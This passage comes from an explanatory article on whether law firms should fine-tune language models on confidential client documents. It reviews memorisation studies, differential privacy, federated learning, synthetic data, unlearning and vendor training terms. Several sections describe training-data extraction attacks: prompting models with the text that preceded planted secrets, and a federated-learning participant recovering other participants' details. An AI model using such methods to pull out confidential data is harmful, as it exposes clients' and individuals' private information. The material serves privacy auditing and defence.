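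This is probably the most useful research result for a firm that builds training examples from past deals. When the answer is a finished clause with a 12 per cent cap, the model can copy the number if the input is a term sheet that includes it. If the input is only "draft the liability clause for this client's purchase", the model has to memorise the number to get the answer right. Whoever prepares the data should therefore check that every confidential fact in the answer also appears in the input, or replace it with an invented one in both. This precaution doesn't work for training on whole contracts, because the model then has to predict every number in them.

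Memorisation also depends on when a secret appears in training and what other secrets appear with it. For one small model, moving eight appearances of the same codes from the start of training to the end raised the median exposure from 3.3 to 6.8. Adding other canaries that were repeated more often could raise the exposure of codes that appeared only once or twice. An audit with a few lightly repeated canaries might therefore find no memorisation in a model that would memorise the same strings in a different mixture. A firm should plant secrets at several levels of repetition, put some of them late in training, and test with the secret both present and absent.

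### What fine-tuned models give back

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 training examples, varying how often each appeared from one to 50 times. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on this data. They then gave each model the text that preceded a planted item and checked whether its reply contained that item.

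When each secret appeared five times in the training data, Llama-3.2-1B returned 16 per cent of them. It returned 64 per cent at ten copies and 95 per cent at twenty. Gemma-2-2B returned 88 per cent at ten copies, while Gemma-3-1B returned almost nothing at ten but 62 per cent at fifty. The researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at each level of repetition. Recovery rose from zero with one copy to 98 per cent with fifty, which rules out the explanation that the more frequent secrets happened to be easier to recover.

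Ten copies is not many in a law firm, where a purchase agreement goes through a dozen drafts and the cap appears again in emails, summaries and the closing set. Removing duplicates before training would help, but successive drafts of one contract are near-duplicates, and *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) notes that these are harder to remove than exact duplicates.

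The test also favoured the attacker because Noor and colleagues trained the models to output personal details, and the attacker knew the exact words before each secret. Someone at the firm might well know the standard words before a liability cap, but those words come before hundreds of different caps. To get the competitor's figure, they would probably need a prompt that also identified the deal.

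The hospital study's results are less alarming. Its 26,306 discharge summaries contained patients' and doctors' names in the inputs, but the model's task was to write a follow-up plan that left them out. Szep and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B the text before a name and the name's first letter. The model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after, but each total included only 15 different names. How often a name appeared in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it.

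These findings are consistent with those of Noor and colleagues if repetition matters most when the model must write the secret itself. Names in the header of a medical report appeared often but didn't help with the task. In a contract-drafting model, party names and figures are part of the task, so the results for planted secrets are probably the better guide.

The effect of model size is less clear than the early studies suggested. In the hospital tests, larger models generally completed more names even before fine-tuning, perhaps because they are better at guessing. But fine-tuning increased the number of names completed by the small Llama models and reduced it for the 8-billion-parameter one, from 83 to 48. None of these experiments used a model close in size to those in commercial legal products, so a vendor cannot rely on them to show that its model is safe.

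### Differential privacy

Testing can only find leaks that somebody thought to look for. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation reveals. Let D and D′ be two training collections that differ in one record, A the training process, and S any set of possible results, such as all models that answer "12 per cent" when asked about the competitor's cap. The training is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

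P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here a smaller ε (epsilon) means stricter protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure that the following examples ignore. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If the model would have a 1 per cent chance of giving that answer without the record, including the record can raise the chance to at most about 2.7 per cent.

The limit applies to one record, and a client usually has many. Suppose the collection contains fifty of the competitor's documents, each protected at ε = 0.1, so that one document can raise a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. The fifty together are protected only at ε = 50 × 0.1 = 5, which allows a factor of about 148. A 1 per cent chance could rise to about 99 per cent without breaking the guarantee.

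A firm should therefore ask what counts as a record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that protection for each example "carries limited meaning" in most real applications and prefers protection for each user or organisation. For a law firm, the natural unit is the client. This is demanding because training must then hide whether a client's files were included at all, and one large client may have supplied a third of the training data.

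The usual training method repeats the same steps for each batch of examples. For each example, the software calculates the parameter change that would improve the prediction. It scales down any change above a fixed size so that an unusual example doesn't have too much influence. It then sums the changes, adds random noise in proportion to the fixed size, and updates the model.

Noor and colleagues tested the scaling with and without the noise. Scaling alone delayed leakage in some models but did not stop it, and Llama returned every secret that appeared fifty times. With noise added at ε = 5, none of the four models returned any planted secret in 9,600 attempts. The formal guarantee applied to each example separately, so for a secret with fifty copies it was only ε = 250, which is no protection. The result is encouraging evidence about the attacks they tried, but the mathematics does not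 guarantee it.

The noise made the models worse at their ordinary tasks. One task, a rough proxy for reading a contract, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

| Model | Copies at which at least half the secrets leaked, without privacy | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
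| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached at 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Training with differential privacy can also make a model get more facts wrong than ordinary training does. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on the same topics, and checked the claims. On AI topics, which were mostly too recent for the original model, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at the stricter setting of ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so training at the stricter setting did not improve its accuracy. The private models made up facts in place of those they had failed to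 learn, which is a serious fault in a legal tool.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2. Tests on about a million training passages found no memorisation. The model answered 11 per cent of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40 per cent for a similar model without the protection, and Google judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. A purchase agreement of 40,000 tokens would fill about forty sequences, so the guarantee for the whole agreement would weaken to about ε = 80.

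Researchers are trying to protect training data with less loss of usefulness. *TRAP* reports a defence that lowers the worst leakage while reducing usefulness only slightly, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. *DP-SelFT* (2026) proposes training only selected layers, because private fine-tuning still often makes models substantially less useful. A low ε alone does not show how much a model will leak. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that models trained on the same data with the same ε could leak very different amounts, depending on settings such as the learning rate, and that tuning those settings for better performance often increased leakage. A vendor that advertises differential privacy should be able to state ε, δ, the unit of protection and the results of its own extraction tests. The US standards agency NIST published guidelines in 2025 to help buyers assess such claims.

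Part of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because differential privacy works by stopping the model from depending on any one record. The model can still learn wording that appears in hundreds of clients' contracts, despite the added noise, but it should not learn a clause that only the competitor negotiated. The method is therefore designed to prevent the model from learning a firm's most unusual deals, even if the firm wants it to.

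### Federated learning, synthetic data and other alternatives

In federated learning, several firms train one model without pooling their files. Each firm trains a copy on its own machines and sends the changed parameters to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back. The vendor never receives the documents, but the final model, which everyone receives, may have memorised some of them.

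In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this risk with Chinese legal documents divided among five simulated participants. One participant prompted the shared model with the words that came before personal details in its own files, hoping the model would continue with details from another participant's files. The most successful attack recovered 56.6 per cent of the 8,870 details that only another participant held.

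That figure greatly overstates what the joint training leaked. The attack took about 45 million attempts, and many of the details were names, addresses and birthdays, some of which a model can guess. The documents were also public, so the models had probably seen some of them before. With a smaller set of prompts, one model produced 2,566 of the victim's details before the joint training and 2,568 after it. Each set had about 400 details that the other lacked, which could be chance. This also explains why replacing personal details with asterisks before training only reduced the attack's success on another model from 22.9 to 22.7 per cent.

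Hu and colleagues also tested two models that had not trained on Chinese legal texts, and recovered 23 and 26 per cent of the details after one round of joint training. They treat this as proof that the leak is real, but the result would be more convincing alongside the same models' rates before joint training. Even so, federated learning by itself offers no protection against memorisation, and a firm that joins such a scheme would be sharing a model with its rivals.

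Synthetic data replaces real documents with invented ones that resemble them. A firm could have a model write a thousand fictional purchase agreements in the style of the firm's own, then train on those. However, the generator may copy real facts into the fiction. Vendors often check for this by measuring how similar each synthetic record is to the originals, but *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that such checks are not a true privacy mechanism. A fictional agreement in which the buyer of a racehorse-testing company accepts a 12 per cent cap could pass the check because every sentence is new, even if those details came from a real client's deal.

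Generating the documents with differential privacy solves that problem but brings back that method's drawbacks, including the loss of rare clauses. Synthetic data is safest when the generator never sees client files. Lawyers can describe the kinds of deals and mistakes they want covered, and a model can write examples from those descriptions. These examples teach format and house style but cannot teach what the market pays.

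Separate add-on weights suit a large client with repetitive work. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters that can be loaded when needed. A firm could train one set on the client's files and let only that client's team load it. If the client leaves, the firm can remove everything the model learned from those files by deleting the set.

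The add-on weights are not private. Noor and colleagues used LoRA for all their fine-tuning, so the extraction rates they report are for add-on weights. A stolen set is as sensitive as the files it was trained on, and loading the wrong set breaches the ethical wall. The arrangement also does not separate people within the client's team. If the competitor has told the firm to keep a planned sale from some of the lawyers who do its routine work, that matter needs its own set of weights or must be left out of training.

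Unlearning is meant to remove particular information from a model already trained on it. One common version, described by Saha and Sinha, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to make chosen passages less probable. This takes much less computation than retraining and usually leaves the model's other abilities almost intact. In the hospital study, unlearning and a related method that trains the model to prefer redacted text gave more consistent results than differential privacy, which was unstable in training.

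Unlearning requires someone to list what the model should forget. For a former client, that means every draft, email and summary in which the client's terms appear. Saha and Sinha cite evidence that removing some records can make others easier to detect. A model that no longer produces a passage in response to the tester's prompts may also still produce it for someone else. A firm that has promised to delete a client's information therefore cannot honestly certify the deletion if it has relied on unlearning alone. It can certify that it retrained the model without the files, or that it deleted a separate set of add-on weights.

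### What current terms allow

Training terms differ mainly between consumer and business products. *Position* recorded the consumer terms in September 2025, the month Anthropic stopped requiring consumers' explicit agreement before training on their chats.

| Product | Does the company train on conversations? | Point to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Anthropic keeps chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user doesn't opt out |
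| ChatGPT Free and Plus | Yes, unless the user opts out | A rating can send the whole conversation to training despite an opt-out |
| Google Gemini | Yes on free accounts, but not on prompts from paid ones | Google may still use feedback from paid accounts |
| Grok | Yes, unless the user opts out | xAI cannot remove data from a model it has already trained |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's business products | Not by default | Whether anyone at the firm has opted in |
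| LexisNexis Protégé | Not on prompts, according to LexisNexis | Whether the contract also covers documents and ratings |
| Thomson Reuters CoCounsel | The general privacy statement lets the company use personal information to improve services | Whether the firm's own contract forbids it |

Legal vendors' promises are generally better, but a firm should check which data they cover. A promise not to train on "prompts" may leave out uploaded files, the system's answers, corrections and ratings. A vendor that promises not to train on "customer data" may define the term to exclude data from which it has removed names, and the racehorse note shows that removing names can do little to protect a client.

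A safer clause would bar the vendor from using prompts, documents, answers, edits, ratings, or anything derived from them to train or tune a model that anyone outside the firm can use. It should list embeddings and de-identified text as derived material. It can still let the vendor count the queries, errors and response times it needs to run the service. The clause should also bind the model provider and take precedence over later changes to the published terms. Anthropic's change to its consumer policy shows that a company can withdraw a promise that exists only on its website.

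Firms should also check what the system's feedback buttons do. If a thumbs-up sends the conversation to the vendor for training, any associate can disclose a client's information without knowing it. An administrator should be able to switch the button off or keep the ratings inside the firm.

### Should client data train shared models?

Some would forbid using client data to improve models altogether. Once a shared model has trained on a client's agreement, the firm cannot say who might receive the terms or reliably take them back. The potential benefit is also doubtful, because information common to many deals is available elsewhere, such as in the acquisition agreements that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The remaining information is specific to a few clients, who are entitled to keep it secret.

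Small firms have a good argument against a ban on training with client data. A firm with a million documents can tune its own model, while a sole practitioner can benefit from other lawyers' experience only through a shared model. A ban would widen the gap between them without addressing retrieval, which is the more immediate danger. The argument would be stronger if anyone had measured a benefit from client data that public documents, synthetic examples and paid reviewers could not provide. Until someone does, the ban seems right for the text of client documents.

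Others think the client's informed consent is enough. The duty of confidentiality protects the client, so the client should be free to waive it, perhaps for a discount. The ABA's ethics committee takes this approach to self-learning tools. Consent works well when the firm tunes a separate model for the client, and the client will benefit from the model, understands which files the firm will use and can have the model deleted.

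Consent works much less well for a shared model, where it is necessary but does not make the use of client data safe. The competitor cannot consent on behalf of the founder whose personal data is in the agreement, and the agreement may require the competitor to keep its terms secret. The lawyer would have to explain a risk that researchers cannot yet estimate for large models, and that changes with the order of the training data. A client that later withdraws consent can stop further training but probably cannot get its information out of the existing model.

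The more moderate view that vendors and firms may use client data in aggregate is broadly right. An average of indemnity caps, for example, is useful to everybody and doesn't show any single client's terms. But an average can still reveal a deal's terms when it is updated. Suppose a firm reports an average cap of 10 per cent over 29 deals, then adds a competitor's deal and reports 10.07 per cent over 30. Anyone who saw both figures can calculate the competitor's cap, with a small rounding error, as 30 × 10.07 − 29 × 10 = 12.1 per cent.

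Differential privacy works much better for this problem than for training on text. If the firm restricts the caps it counts to between 0 and 20 per cent, changing one deal can move an average of thirty deals by at most 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67 percentage points. For protection at ε = 1, the firm adds random noise that is typically about that size. The published average might be 10.7 instead of 10.07, which is still accurate enough for a negotiation. Anyone who tries the subtraction multiplies the noise by about thirty, so their answer is typically wrong by 20 points or more. Each new release weakens the protection, so the firm should publish the figure once a year rather than after every deal.

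Adding noise hides which client contributed which number, but the firm still needs permission to use the numbers. Clients who mostly sell companies may object to a statistic that helps buyers bargain against them. The firm should describe this use in its engagement letters, leave out the data of clients who refuse, and not publish averages for very narrow categories, such as companies that make blood tests for racehorses.
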